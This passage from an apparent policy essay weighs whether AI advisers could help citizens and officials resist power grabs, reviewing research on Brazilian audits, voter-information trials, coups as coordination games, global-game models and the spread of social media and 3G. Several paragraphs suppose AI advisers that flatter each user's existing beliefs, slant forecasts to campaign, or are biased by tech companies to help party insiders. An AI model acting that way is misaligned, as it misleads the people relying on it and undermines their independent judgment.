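On average, the audits made no clear difference to re-election. Mayors audited before the election were 3.6 percentage points less likely to win again, with a standard error of 5.3 points. But that average includes both mayors whom the audits found corrupt and mayors whom they cleared. Where auditors reported two violations, such as a rigged tender or fake receipts, publication before the election cut the mayor's chance of re-election by about 7 points, from a baseline of a little over 40%. Where they reported three, the drop was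 almost 14 points. Ferraz and Finan infer that voters already expected some corruption, so they punished only mayors who were more corrupt than expected and tended to reward clean ones.

Local radio seems to have mattered a great deal. When auditors found three violations, the audit cut the mayor's chance of re-election by 16 percentage points in municipalities with one local AM station and by less than 4 in those with none. When they found no corruption in a municipality with a station, the mayor's chance rose by 17 points.

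These estimates are less certain than the use of a lottery might lead readers to think. The 7-point and 14-point figures come from a model that leaves out 11 municipalities with more than five violations. With those included, the estimated effect of each additional violation is about half as large and not statistically significant, although a version of the model that allows for a curved relationship does find a significant fall at three violations. The lottery also didn't determine which municipalities had radio stations, but the radio result held up when Ferraz and Finan accounted for differences in literacy, income, urbanisation and local institutions.

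The study supports Hadshar's claim about a few key people. Most voters probably never read an audit report but heard about it from a radio host or the mayor's opponent. After auditors found corruption in the small city of Viçosa, the challenger explained it to voters by handing out pamphlets about the audit and showing it on a large screen downtown. The mayor lost by 200 votes.

An AI adviser can't replace the authority to obtain records. The municipality of São Francisco do Conde paid R$5 million for about nine kilometres of road that should have cost roughly R$1 million. An AI adviser could have flagged the price by comparing it with similar roads, but only if it had the receipts. The auditors got those receipts because they were sent by the federal government.

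### Flyers, text messages and no effect

A larger set of experiments found much less. In Metaketa I, seven research teams planned coordinated trials of voter information in six developing countries and registered their joint analysis before seeing any results. The Indian trial was not completed. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of the other six, two in Uganda and one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico.

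In the two months before an election, the teams gave randomly chosen voters factual, non-partisan information about how incumbents had performed compared with other politicians. They delivered it privately, by flyer, text message or video. In every country but Mexico, they first asked voters what they believed, so they could tell whether the information was good or bad news for each person. After the election, they asked people how they had voted.

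Across 24,007 observations, good news raised support for the incumbent by an estimated 0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 3.2). Bad news raised it by an estimated 0.4 points (−2.8 to 3.5). Neither result is distinguishable from zero. Dunning and colleagues then reran the analysis in thousands of ways, and fewer than 1% of the versions showed a significant effect on vote choice.

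Voters didn't already know what the teams told them. The correlation between what they had believed about their politicians and how those politicians had performed was only 0.05. But the information did not change their views of the politicians' honesty or effort, and in some of the trials many people had not understood it well. The check therefore failed before voters had to weigh honesty against other things they wanted.

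An AI adviser might do better here than a flyer, because a voter can ask it what a rejected set of accounts means and why it matters. But the voter has to be curious enough to ask, whereas the flyers reached people without their asking. We can't tell from the trials or the audits which effect is larger.

### Why the audits worked better than the flyers

The contrast is smaller than it looks, because Ferraz and Finan found no significant average effect either. They found an effect only when they separated mildly corrupt mayors from very corrupt ones. That separation can't fully explain the contrast, though, because Dunning and colleagues also separated good news from bad and still found no effect.

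The subject matter doesn't explain the difference well either. The Brazilian trial in Metaketa I told voters about irregularities in their municipality's spending, much as the audits had, but it too found no significant effect on how people voted.

The more likely explanation is how the information was delivered. The audit results reached whole towns through the radio and through political rivals, who had good reason to keep talking about them. The trials reached people one at a time, usually with a single message. Three of the Metaketa teams also tried informing voters in public, where people could see that their neighbours had heard the information too. Dunning and colleagues pooled these three trials and found a large effect for good news, most of it from one trial, and none for bad news. This is suggestive, but it is weak evidence that publicity helps voters punish politicians.

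The two studies also measured different things. Ferraz and Finan mainly measured whether the mayor won, and a small shift in votes can decide a close race. They estimate that among mayors who ran again, each additional violation in a published audit cut the margin of victory by 3.4 percentage points. In a two-candidate race, fewer than two voters in a hundred would have to change sides to produce that drop. The Metaketa trials could reliably detect a change only if it affected at least about five voters in a hundred. An effect too small for the trials to detect could still have caused some mayors to lose.

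Giving every citizen a good adviser to use alone looks more like Metaketa I than like the Brazilian audits. The audits suggest spending first on the people who uncover information and those who pass it on. In the invented example, that would mean the reporter who covers parliament and the opposition's legal staff. Voters would use their own advisers mainly to check what the reporter and legal staff tell them.

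### When voters see the threat and accept it

Some voters know that a politician is undermining democracy and vote for him anyway. In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) asked 1,691 Americans to choose 16 times between two invented candidates for a state legislature. They randomly varied the candidates' parties, policies and personal details. In some pairs, one candidate also held an undemocratic position, such as that a governor of his own party should ignore rulings by judges appointed by the other party.

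In a survey experiment, taking an undemocratic position cut a candidate's vote share from 50.0% to 38.3%, a penalty of 11.7 points. The penalty was only 3.5 points in match-ups with the combinations of party and policy that usually occur in real elections. When the undemocratic candidate came from the respondent's own party and the alternative came from the other party, only 13.1% of the candidate's expected supporters deserted. The vast majority of respondents had correctly rated these positions as undemocratic one to three weeks earlier, so ignorance doesn't explain why so few deserted.

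Graham and Svolik's model helps show what an adviser could and couldn't change. Voter *i*'s payoff from candidate *j* is

*u*(*i*, *j*) = −Σ α(*k*) [*x*(*i*, *k*) − *x*(*j*, *k*)]² − δ*M*(*j*)

The sum runs over issues *k*. For each issue, *x*(*i*, *k*) is the policy the voter wants, *x*(*j*, *k*) is the policy the candidate offers, and α(*k*) is how much the voter cares about it. *M*(*j*) measures how undemocratic the candidate is, and δ is how much the voter cares about that. An adviser can correct mistaken beliefs about the candidates' policies or about *M*. It can't directly raise δ this way, because a voter who cares little about democracy is not making a factual error.

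Even with δ fixed, the penalty shrinks as the candidates move apart. Suppose the only issue is taxes, on a scale from 0 to 10, with α = 1 and δ = 4. If the candidates stand at 4 and 6, and the one at 6 is undemocratic, he loses the voters between 5 and 6, who are closer to him on taxes but not by enough to outweigh his being undemocratic. If the candidates stand at 2 and 8 instead, the undemocratic one at 8 loses only the voters between 5 and 5.33, because voters above 5.33 would lose too much under the other candidate's tax policy.

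A real election in Montana fits this pattern. The day before a 2017 special election for the US House of Representatives, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Many people had already voted by absentee ballot, so Graham and Svolik could compare them with those who voted the next day. They estimate that he lost 3.6% of the election-day vote because of the assault, with the losses concentrated in politically moderate precincts. He still won the election. The case is only loosely comparable to the clause on page 60, because an assault is not a plan to weaken a check on power, but it does show how voters responded to misconduct they could understand without an adviser.

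This is a serious problem for Hadshar's argument, but it doesn't refute it. A candidate who pays no penalty and beats a single opponent by less than 7 points would lose with a penalty of 3.5 points. However, Graham and Svolik point out that politicians in safe districts may have little to fear. Voters also punished undemocratic candidates somewhat more when both candidates came from the same party, by 13.3% against 10.4%. An adviser might therefore do more good in a primary, where rejecting such a candidate doesn't mean helping the other side. But people were harshest on undemocratic candidates from the party they opposed, and in most states they can't vote in that party's primary.

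Better foresight might also change some votes without changing δ. The experiment described each position in a neutral line, without mentioning its consequences, and deliberately used small violations rather than a sharp turn towards dictatorship. An adviser could tell a supporter of the governing party that the clause on page 60 will still be law when the other party chooses the speaker. This appeal to his ordinary interests fits Hadshar's argument well, though Graham and Svolik didn't test it. But an honest adviser might also have to tell him that his party is less likely to lose if the election commission is friendly to it.

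Another reply is that voters are only one check, and judges and civil servants have professional duties that voters don't. This reply is weaker where those institutions have become partisan. *Trump and the Crisis of Liberal Democracy* describes how extreme polarization in the United States makes it easier for parties to capture the institutions meant to check power and use them to their advantage. A judge who owes his career to one party may treat the clause much as that party's voters do.

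### When the defenders learn too late

Knowledge also does little for people who can no longer act on it. Even an excellent analysis of the clause won't help much once the speaker has appointed three acting members and the commission has moved the polling stations. The opposition can still protest or sue, but the commission now runs the election at which voters would have punished the government.

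Hadshar replies by asking why people failed to see the done deed coming and organise against it. This is a good reply for gradual backsliding. The clause was public for weeks before the vote, when a few government legislators with doubts could have forced an amendment. Advisers that helped people notice a month earlier would have given the defenders means that they later lost. Earlier notice raises the last of the five probabilities as well as the first, so the 16% ceiling in the example is too pessimistic for threats that develop slowly and in public.

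The reply is weaker for plans made in secret. A group of officers can prepare a coup without publishing anything, and a president and the head of an AI company can agree in private on what each will do for the other. Advisers could look for indirect signs, such as unusual transfers of commanders, but they might raise many false alarms. Defenders who foresee a danger may still fail to organise against it because each waits for the others to move. Hadshar told Qureshi that tools that help citizens coordinate can also help people stage a coup.

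The means to act on better judgment may also shrink over time. In the interview, Hadshar describes a future United States that still holds elections, but in which biased AI systems run by big technology companies help party insiders choose the candidates. Few people have jobs, so the candidates compete by offering better state handouts, and a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment. Citizens in this scenario could understand their position very well and still have little to bargain with, because nobody needs their labour. AI advisers would have to warn them years earlier, while striking would still give them leverage.

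## Why shared knowledge matters more than private knowledge

A judge who understands what a president is doing may still uphold his decree if she expects the other judges to uphold it. Ruling against him alone could end her career and would not change the outcome. On a court of nine, she might gladly rule against him if she expected four colleagues to join her. Each judge's choice depends on what she expects the others to do, so nine well-informed judges can uphold a decree they all think is unlawful.

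### Citizens who police the state

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats policing rights as this kind of coordination problem. He argues that democracy is stable only when its limits are self-enforcing, meaning that officials respect them out of self-interest. Officials will do so if they expect enough citizens to act together against anyone who oversteps.

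Weingast adds that citizens' unequal positions make the problem hard for them to solve on their own. Suppose a president can survive resistance from either of two regions but not both. He takes $3 billion from the north and gives $1 billion of it to the south. If both regions resisted, at a cost of half a billion each, he would have to undo the whole scheme. The north would gladly resist if the south joined, but the south would lose by joining unless it expects to be the next victim and to need the north's help.

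An AI adviser could warn the south that it may well be next, but couldn't guarantee that the north would defend the south in return. The two regions may also disagree about whether the president has done anything wrong, since the south can sincerely see the scheme as ordinary redistribution. A rule both had accepted beforehand, such as a ban on special taxes for one region, would help because each could expect the other to recognise a breach.

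### Coups as coordination games

Soldiers deciding whether to join a coup also have to guess what others will do. Singh's *Seizing Power* draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. In an interview excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups* (2019), Singh says officers mainly want to avoid a civil war. Each therefore wants to be on the side the others choose. Singh rejects the idea that a coup works like a battle, which the stronger side wins, or an election, which the more popular side wins.

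Plotters respond by trying to convince everyone that they have already won. Singh calls this "making a fact", and Australian Outlook describes it as bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has defected. The plotters need a public broadcast for this bluff, because each officer has to know that the others heard it too. A broadcast creates common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

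Venezuela's opposition leader, Juan Guaidó, failed to create shared knowledge in 2019 when he called on the army to abandon President Nicolás Maduro. He announced this on Twitter at about five in the morning. In GZERO Media's *Why Juan Guaidó’s “Coup” Failed*, Singh estimates that a viral tweet reaches 2% of the population over five days, while everyone in the army hears a broadcast at once. An officer who saw the tweet couldn't tell how many others had seen it, and following Guaidó's account could have got him into trouble with military intelligence. The soldiers standing behind Guaidó were too junior to show that any general supported him.

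But a broadcast isn't always enough. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz notes that plotters in Turkey seized the state broadcaster, CNN Turk and a newspaper in 2016 and still failed. She grants that Singh also considers the quality of the message, and that a garbled one helped defeat Hugo Chávez's coup attempt in Venezuela. But she suspects that plotters can send a convincing message only if soldiers or the public already doubt the government's legitimacy. If she is right, expectations depend partly on grievances and loyalties that advice would do little to change.

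### A game of resistance

A simple game shows how much people can achieve with private knowledge when they depend on each other. Suppose a regime falls if the share of citizens who resist is greater than its strength, θ. If θ is 0.3, more than 30% must resist. Someone who resists loses *c*, which is between 0 and 1, whether or not the regime falls, and gains 1 if it does. Someone who stays home gets 0, so resisting is worthwhile only if the regime's chance of falling is greater than *c*.

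If θ were common knowledge and between 0 and 1, two outcomes would be stable. Everyone could resist because they expected everyone else to, and the regime would fall, or everyone could stay home because they expected everyone else to, and the regime would survive.

Now suppose that nobody knows θ, but each citizen has a private reading of it, equal to θ plus a random error. The errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. Their precision, β, is 1 divided by the variance, so a typical error of 0.1 means a precision of 100. Citizens have no other information about θ. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (Lukyanov and Makhmudova, 2026) builds on a game of this form.

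Citizens resist if their reading is below some cutoff *k*. When the regime's strength is θ, the share with readings below *k* is Φ(√β(*k* − θ)), where Φ(*t*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *t*. This share shrinks as θ rises, so at exactly one strength, *T*, it equals the strength itself:

*T* = Φ(√β(*k* − *T*))

Regimes weaker than *T* fall and stronger ones survive. A citizen whose reading is exactly *k* must be indifferent between resisting and staying home, so she must think the chance that θ is below *T* is exactly *c*:

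Φ(√β(*T* − *k*)) = *c*

Because the normal distribution is symmetric, this also means that Φ(√β(*k* − *T*)) = 1 − *c*. The left-hand side is the same expression that equals *T* in the first equation. Therefore

*T* = 1 − *c*

and the precision β has dropped out.

The reason is that the citizen at the cutoff doesn't know how her reading compares with other people's. For all she knows, 10%, 50% or 90% of them have lower readings and will resist. If everyone's readings become more accurate, they move closer together, but she is just as unsure of her place among them. This table shows what happens with different costs and typical errors:

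| Cost of resisting | Typical private error | Citizens resist if their reading is below | Regime falls if its strength is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.375 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.397 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.625 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.603 | 0.6 |

More accurate private advice still helps citizens avoid resisting in vain. If resisting has a cost of 0.6 and the advice has a typical error of 0.1, about 10% of citizens resist a regime of strength 0.5. With an error of 0.01, almost nobody does. But the regime survives either way, even though it would fall if everyone resisted.

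If objectors stand to lose 0.4 instead of 0.6, the result does change, because regimes with strengths between 0.4 and 0.6 now fall. A strike fund or a law protecting whistleblowers could reduce the loss this much. An adviser might reduce it a little by finding a safer lawful way to object. But the loss depends mostly on how harshly the regime punishes people, and the regime's own adviser could help it choose whom to punish.

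The threshold also rises if some people, whom Lukyanov and Makhmudova call partisans, resist regardless of what they expect others to do. If partisans make up a share *s* of the population, the threshold becomes *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*). With a cost *c* of 0.6, it rises from 0.4 to 0.46 when 10% of people are partisans. A few judges and reporters who do their duty regardless can therefore matter, but an AI adviser doesn't give people that sense of duty.

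The game ignores free riding. In it, only those who resist can benefit from a would-be autocrat's failure, whereas in real life people who stay home benefit too. A purely selfish citizen, as one of a million, might stay home even if he were sure the others would win. The game fits better where taking part brings its own reward, such as pride, or where staying out is dangerous. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) models coups this way. The winners purge the losers, so undecided people have a reason to move early instead of letting others take the risk.

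### What a public signal changes

Suppose everyone also sees the same report, perhaps on television, and knows that everyone else sees it. The report puts the regime's strength at *z*, which is θ plus an error with precision α. Citizens now average their private reading with the report, giving each a weight proportional to its precision. The equation for the share who resist stays the same, but the citizen at the cutoff is now indifferent when

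Φ(√(α + β) [*T* − (β*k* + α*z*)/(α + β)]) = *c*

Roldan, in *Macroeconomic Applications of Global Games*, gives an equivalent pair of equations. Eliminating *k* leaves

Φ⁻¹(*T*) = (α/√β)(*T* − *z*) + √(1 + α/β) Φ⁻¹(1 − *c*)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. If the report contains no information, α is zero and *T* is again 1 − *c*. Otherwise the threshold depends on what the report said.

Suppose the cost is 0.6, the typical private error is 0.1 and the typical public error is 0.3. A report that estimates the regime's strength at 0.2 raises the threshold from 0.4 to about 0.55, while a report of 0.6 lowers it to about 0.26. A regime with a true strength of 0.45 would survive without a report but fall after a report of 0.2.

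The report has this effect even though its typical error is three times that of the citizens' own readings. If each citizen had instead received an equally accurate report with its own independent error, the threshold would have stayed at 0.4. A public report also changes what citizens expect of each other, because each knows the others are reacting to it.

A sufficiently precise public report makes several outcomes possible. Morris and Shin first presented this model in a 1999 working paper on the price of debt. The game is certain to have a single outcome only if

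β ≥ α²/2π

Both sides of the equation for *T* rise with *T*, the left with a slope of at least √(2π), or about 2.5, and the right with a slope of α/√β. If α/√β is greater than √(2π), the equation can have more than one solution. With a typical private error of 0.1, this becomes possible when the public error is smaller than about 0.2.

Suppose both errors are 0.1 and the regime's reported strength is 0.45. One possible threshold is then close to 0 and another is close to 1. (A third, near 0.48, is unstable, because a small change in expectations would move people away from it.) If the report is exactly right, the regime falls if people expect each other to resist and survives if they don't, and they can't tell from the evidence which to expect.

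Private and public knowledge are also harder to separate in practice than in this game. *Crises and Prices*, by Angeletos and Werning, adds a financial market whose price combines traders' private information and becomes a public signal. When the noise is small enough, several outcomes are always possible. Polls, newspapers and betting markets could likewise combine the judgments people form using AI advisers and make them public. In the example with a private error of 0.1 and a public error of 0.3, cutting both errors to a third would allow more than one outcome. So the claim that better private advice doesn't change the threshold holds only as long as the advice stays private.

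Public information still does not reliably help the defenders. A report that the regime is strong protects the regime even if the report is false, and people can coordinate on staying home as well as on resisting.

### When the regime can bias the evidence

*Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond 2013) studies a similar game in which the regime can use propaganda to look stronger than it is. Edmond finds that the effect of better information technology depends on how it improves the information.

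The regime becomes harder to overthrow if the number of signals available to citizens stays fixed and each becomes precise enough. Adding signals raises both their total precision and the resources needed to manipulate them, and the regime becomes easier to overthrow unless there are strong economies of scale in information control, meaning that biasing a hundred sources takes only slightly more resources than biasing one.

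Precise signals could help a regime that lies, roughly because they are tightly bunched, so a small exaggeration can push nearly all of them past the cutoff at once. Citizens may suspect the exaggeration, but they can't easily tell a strong regime from a weaker one that has spent resources to look strong.

If this carries over to AI advisers, a ruler could become more secure as the systems improve, provided that almost everyone in his country relies on the same two or three and he can bias the facts those systems use. Adding independent advisers and newspapers would make manipulation harder, unless the state could influence them all through a single data feed or licensing office.

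Lukyanov and Makhmudova assume the opposite, that citizens take what they see at face value. They also let the opposition spend on propaganda. They find that a regime on the brink of collapse stops spending on propaganda while the opposition keeps spending. But this result depends on their assuming that a regime that barely survives gains almost nothing by surviving, which is hard to believe of a ruler who expects prison if he loses.

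An adviser that exposed propaganda would make real people less like the trusting citizens in that model and more like Edmond's, who are not guaranteed to win. More sharing among citizens is not a complete defence either, because in the model in *Authoritarian Propaganda and Social Networks*, propaganda has the greatest impact when information hardly spreads between citizens or spreads almost completely.

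### Whether AI advisers create common knowledge

In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber hopes that AI advisers could help people coordinate without a broadcast. He imagines advisers that people trust, that deserve this trust because they use reliable methods to find the truth, and that have enough of these methods in common for people to trust each other's reasoning. An adviser could then infer that other people's advisers will reach similar conclusions, so its user would learn both that a danger is real and that nearly everyone else is learning the same thing. People who had kept quiet would see that they were in the majority.

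Goldhaber's argument is about a public that wants to stop a dangerous acceleration in AI development, but it also applies to a power grab. A legislator who understood that the clause on page 60 would let the governing party capture the election commission could ask her adviser how many of her colleagues had probably reached the same view. If they all used similar advisers, the answer might give her the confidence to vote against the clause.

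It would do so only if she thought her colleagues had asked too. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that a given colleague asked about the clause, an 80% chance that anyone who asked got the same answer, and a 70% chance that anyone who got it believed it. She should expect only about a third of her colleagues to share her view. They may be making the same calculation about her. A televised speech in the chamber would remove much of this doubt, because she could see who was listening.

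Personalised answers add to the doubt. Goldhaber worries about sycophancy and "person-specific epistemics", where an adviser gives each user convincing arguments for what that user already believes. A legislator who knows that advisers do this can't infer from her own answer what her colleagues have heard. Distrust of advisers has a similar effect. Goldhaber expects many groups to claim that their AI is truthful, and people may struggle to tell which claims are sincere. Government and opposition supporters could each use an adviser that the other side dismisses.

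If everyone used one trusted adviser, these problems would shrink, but its mistakes would no longer cancel out. If it estimated a regime's strength at 0.6 when the truth was 0.3, the error would act like one in the public report above, and a regime that would otherwise have fallen could survive. Independent advisers protect people from shared errors, but leave each person less certain about what the others believe.

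Even an honest adviser would have trouble forecasting resistance. Suppose half the population could stop a president from postponing an election by protesting, and everyone asks the same trusted adviser how many people will turn out tomorrow. If it predicts 80%, people may go because they expect to win, but if it predicts 5%, they may stay home. Either forecast could prove accurate, so the adviser can't choose between them on accuracy alone.

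An adviser that always gave the encouraging number would be campaigning. Goldhaber says that trust and the ability to coordinate disappear once someone writes the answer in advance. A more honest answer would describe both outcomes and what each depends on. Someone else, such as a union or opposition party, would still have to set a time and place and convince people that others will come.

AI advisers may be most useful here when combined with ordinary publicity. A newspaper could print an analysis of the clause on page 60 along with the questions it asked its AI adviser, and readers could ask their own advisers the same questions. Readers would know that others had seen the same analysis, and their own checks would give them a reason to believe it. Radio may have spread the findings of the Brazilian audits in a similar way, though those findings had the authority of the federal auditors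 behind them.

### Coordination tools and the people who would use them

Some tools could address the coordination problem directly. Forethought has sketched an AI facilitator that would interview between 3 and 300 people separately, send the group a summary of their positions, and revise its proposals as they respond. A group of judges or civil servants could use such a tool to find out how many of them object to an order without anyone having to speak up first.

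A tool that collected conditional pledges could do more. Each person would promise to resist only if enough others made the same promise for resistance to succeed. In the game above, someone who pledges gets 1 − *c* if there are enough pledges and 0 if there aren't, so pledging never leaves them worse off. Everyone then has a reason to pledge, and any regime with a strength below 1 falls. Without pledges, at a cost of 0.6, only regimes with a strength below 0.4 fell.

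This result assumes that people keep their pledges, that they know how many are needed, and that the regime can't submit false ones. It also assumes that the list of signers stays secret. A regime that got hold of it would know whom to arrest, and fear of arrest could keep people from signing.

Plotters could use the same tools. A colonel who wants to know whether five other officers would join a coup has to ask them, and any of them might report him. A confidential system that revealed names only if all six agreed would remove much of this risk. Forethought warns that confidential coordination tools could enable coup plots, but it expects some versions to do more good than harm, partly because the rest of society could use them to coordinate against such plots.

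That reply is weaker when the plotters need far fewer people than the defenders do. In Capozza's model, a coup's outcome depends on arms, command and closeness to power, and extra people make no difference. A hundred thousand well-coordinated citizens might therefore do little to stop six colonels in the right positions, unless the citizens changed other officers' minds.

They might also change those minds in the wrong direction. *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat* models a protest as a public signal that helps elites coordinate a coup. In the model, elites overreact to the protest because it is so public. Citizens who protest to defend an election could therefore help bring to power a general who does not intend to hold elections.

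The defenders' main advantage is that they can often act openly. Judges can publish a joint statement, and officers can publicly promise to obey the courts, but plotters usually have to hide until they are ready to move. Tools that help people make public commitments therefore look safer than tools for secret agreements, though people under a harsh regime may need secrecy to resist at all.

If secret tools did help plotters, the share of coups that succeed might not rise. Capozza argues that plotters move as soon as their prospects justify the risk, which keeps the success rate near one-half even when the number of attempts changes a lot. By that reasoning, better tools would mainly increase the number of attempts.

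## What happened when earlier information tools spread

The internet, mobile phones and social media gave millions of people cheap ways to learn about their rulers and organise against them. Their spread is the closest thing we have to a test of broad access to AI advisers, although these tools mainly carried information and connected people, while an AI adviser interprets information and makes recommendations.

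The studies of these tools compare cities or regions where many people had a tool with others where few did, while the national government kept its own sources of information in both. In the notation of the first section, this is roughly a comparison of *p*(1, 1) with *p*(1, 0). The studies can therefore suggest whether the public does better with a tool than without it, but not whether a country would be safer if nobody had it. They also measure protests, votes and opinions, not whether a leader removed a check on his power.

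### VKontakte and the Russian protests of 2011

Young and educated people are more likely both to use social media and to protest, so finding more protests in cities with more social media users would prove little about whether social media causes protest. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020), in *Social Media and Protest Participation*, got around this problem using the early history of VKontakte (VK), Russia's dominant social network. Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University, and invited students to join through a university forum. Their friends and relatives back home tended to join early too, so cities that happened to send many students to the university in Durov's years got a lasting head start with VK. The researchers therefore used the number of students each city had sent in Durov's five-year cohort to predict its VK use in 2011,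 while holding constant the numbers it had sent several years earlier and later.

In December 2011, fraud in the parliamentary elections set off protests across Russia. A study of 625 cities found that 10% more users of VK, a Russian social network, raised a city's chance of a protest on the first weekend by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. VK use in 2011 didn't predict protests in the same cities before VK existed, either in the last years of the Soviet Union or in 1997–2002 and 2005.

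In 2023 Enikolopov and colleagues published a correction to this result, because they had used wrong coordinates for 58 of the cities. The errors had distorted the distances to Moscow and Saint Petersburg, which their analysis held constant. With the right distances, Durov's cohort hardly predicted VK use. They attribute this to the two distances being almost perfectly correlated, which makes an analysis that includes both unreliable. They prefer driving distances, which restore the result. In that version, 10% more VK users raised the chance of a protest by a little over 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.5 to 11, and the number of protesters by about 18%.

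A sceptic might doubt this explanation, because in the version that failed, both distances predicted VK use strongly and precisely, but in opposite directions. That suggests VK did spread further in cities that were close to Saint Petersburg relative to Moscow, in which case the distances were useful for predicting VK use. Either way, cities that sent more students in Durov's years had more protests in 2011, but it is less certain how much of this was due to VK.

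If VK did cause protests, it apparently didn't do so by turning people against the government. The original study found that VK use raised the pro-government vote. The corrected estimates make that rise borderline, so the safer conclusion is only that there is no sign VK reduced support for the government. This fits the content of the posts, which on average were neutral or favourable towards the government.

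The evidence points to coordination instead. In almost every city that had a protest, activists had set up a VK group where people could exchange practical details. The effect was larger in big cities, where organising is harder. Among the larger cities, protests were less common in those where users were split between VK and Facebook, even though people discussed the fraud widely on both networks. People who were already angry seem to have needed a shared place to make plans more than another report of the fraud.

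The protests also did not stop Vladimir Putin from winning the presidential election three months later. Enikolopov and colleagues caution in a 2023 summary that the protests surprised the government, so the results might not hold against a government that had prepared.

### Mobile phones in Africa

*Liberation Technology* (Manacorda and Tesei, 2020) combined maps of mobile phone coverage in Africa from 1998 to 2012 with data on where protests occurred and who took part. Phones increased protest, but only during economic downturns, when people had more grievances and less to lose by missing work to protest. Phone companies may have expanded first into places that were becoming more restless anyway, so the study also used an indirect source of variation in how fast coverage grew. According to the working paper, the resulting estimates were, if anything, larger.

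People with phone coverage responded more strongly both to a worsening economy and to their neighbours' taking part in protests. Manacorda and Tesei attribute the first to better information and the second to better coordination. So phones seem to have helped with both, whereas the evidence on VK in Russia is clear only for coordination.

The dependence on downturns is discouraging for anyone who hopes that broad access will protect institutions. Every household feels a recession, but the clause on page 60 of the invented public administration bill takes no money from anyone. If phones help mainly people who already have a grievance, they may do little against a power grab that most people don't feel. An AI adviser might do better by explaining how the clause will eventually hurt them, but the African data don't test that.

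### Mobile internet and confidence in government

*3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) provides the broadest evidence. It matches the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for ordinary web use, with Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. It also uses differences in 3G coverage linked to lightning, which slows the building of mobile networks for reasons largely unrelated to politics. On average, approval of the government fell as 3G spread.

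One reason is that 3G exposed real corruption. After scandals such as the Panama Papers, a leak about the offshore companies of politicians and other rich people, perceptions of corruption rose more in regions with 3G. In the few countries with the least corruption, 3G raised approval of the government. This resembles how voters responded to the Brazilian audits, and it is mildly reassuring because it suggests that the mobile internet didn't simply make everyone angrier at whoever was in charge.

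Approval fell only where the government didn't censor the internet, and it fell more where the government did censor traditional media. An open internet therefore seems to matter most when a leader already censors newspapers and television, which is common partway through democratic backsliding. But countries that censor the internet differ from others in many ways, so the comparison can't show exactly what would happen if one of them stopped censoring it.

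In Europe, voters acted on their disillusionment. Guriev and colleagues found that as 3G spread, incumbent parties lost votes and anti-establishment populist opposition parties gained them, while other opposition parties made no gains.

This is a kind of accountability, because voters learned something true about their governments and voted accordingly. But removing an incumbent protects checks on power only if the successor respects them. Most populists are not would-be autocrats, but Chávez won office in Venezuela by campaigning against a discredited establishment and then used popular votes to concentrate power. A tool that reveals the failings of people in office but not those of their challengers could help a challenger like Chávez as easily as it hurts the current government.

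### Free access in Beijing

All these studies cover what happened in places where a tool spread. Unlike an experiment in Beijing, none could separate having access to the tool from using it to follow politics.

China's government blocks many foreign websites, including those of the *New York Times* and the BBC. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, recruited about 1,800 students at two universities, one of them among the country's best. They set aside 331 who already used software to get around the blocks and randomly divided the other 1,476 into four groups. One group of 313 got 18 months' free use of a fast, reliable tool that gave access to the whole internet. Another group of 650 got the same tool plus four months of encouragement to read foreign news. A third group got only the encouragement, to check that it had no effect by itself, and the fourth got neither.

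Access alone changed almost nothing. Only 55% of the students who got just the tool activated it, despite repeated reminders. By comparison, 86% of those who won a free account with a Chinese video service activated it within a week. About a quarter of the students who activated the tool didn't use it actively, and fewer than 5% of the active users regularly read foreign news. Multiplying these shares shows that at most about 2% of the group, or roughly six of 313 students, used the tool to read foreign news regularly.

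The active users spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, with Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter at the top. Chen and Yang couldn't see which pages the students opened on those sites, so they can't rule out that some came across politics there. But the students' total time on foreign sites didn't rise when there was more sensitive news.

**Access with encouragement** worked much better, but only after Chen and Yang offered students money. For the first two months, students received newsletters about blocked news sites and how their coverage differed from that of Chinese media, but hardly responded. For the next two months, Chen and Yang offered $2.50 for each correct answer to quizzes whose answers were on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. Students who had activated the tool now spent 5.6 minutes a week on the site. The habit lasted after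 the quizzes ended, and at the end of the experiment 23% of the encouraged students paid to keep the tool.

Few minutes a week were enough to change what the students knew and believed. Compared with students who hadn't read foreign news, the encouraged group:

- correctly answered about 0.9 more of seven questions on censored recent events;
- predicted Chinese growth of 5.9%, about 0.9 points lower, even though accurate guesses earned a bonus;
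- rated their trust in the central government about 1.6 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10;
- were 13.5 points more likely to plan to apply to graduate schools abroad, from a base of 21%.

They were no more likely to report taking part in protests or voting in local elections. Their new knowledge made them want to leave China, which does little to check those in power there.

The knowledge also didn't spread very far. If a student was reading foreign news and knew about a censored event, her roommate was about 13 percentage points more likely to know about it too. In a model based on these results, Chen and Yang find that censorship could survive even if many more people got free access, because so few would use it to look for sensitive news. If every student also got the encouragement, enough of them would read and talk about the news to inform the whole student body. The model doesn't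 account for how the government would respond.

The experiment has limits. Elite students may be more curious than other citizens, or more content with a system that has treated them well. About a quarter of the sample dropped out before the final survey, though at similar rates in every group. Apart from internet use and purchases, nearly all the measures of attitudes and behaviour rely on students' own survey answers.

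### Why the students didn't look

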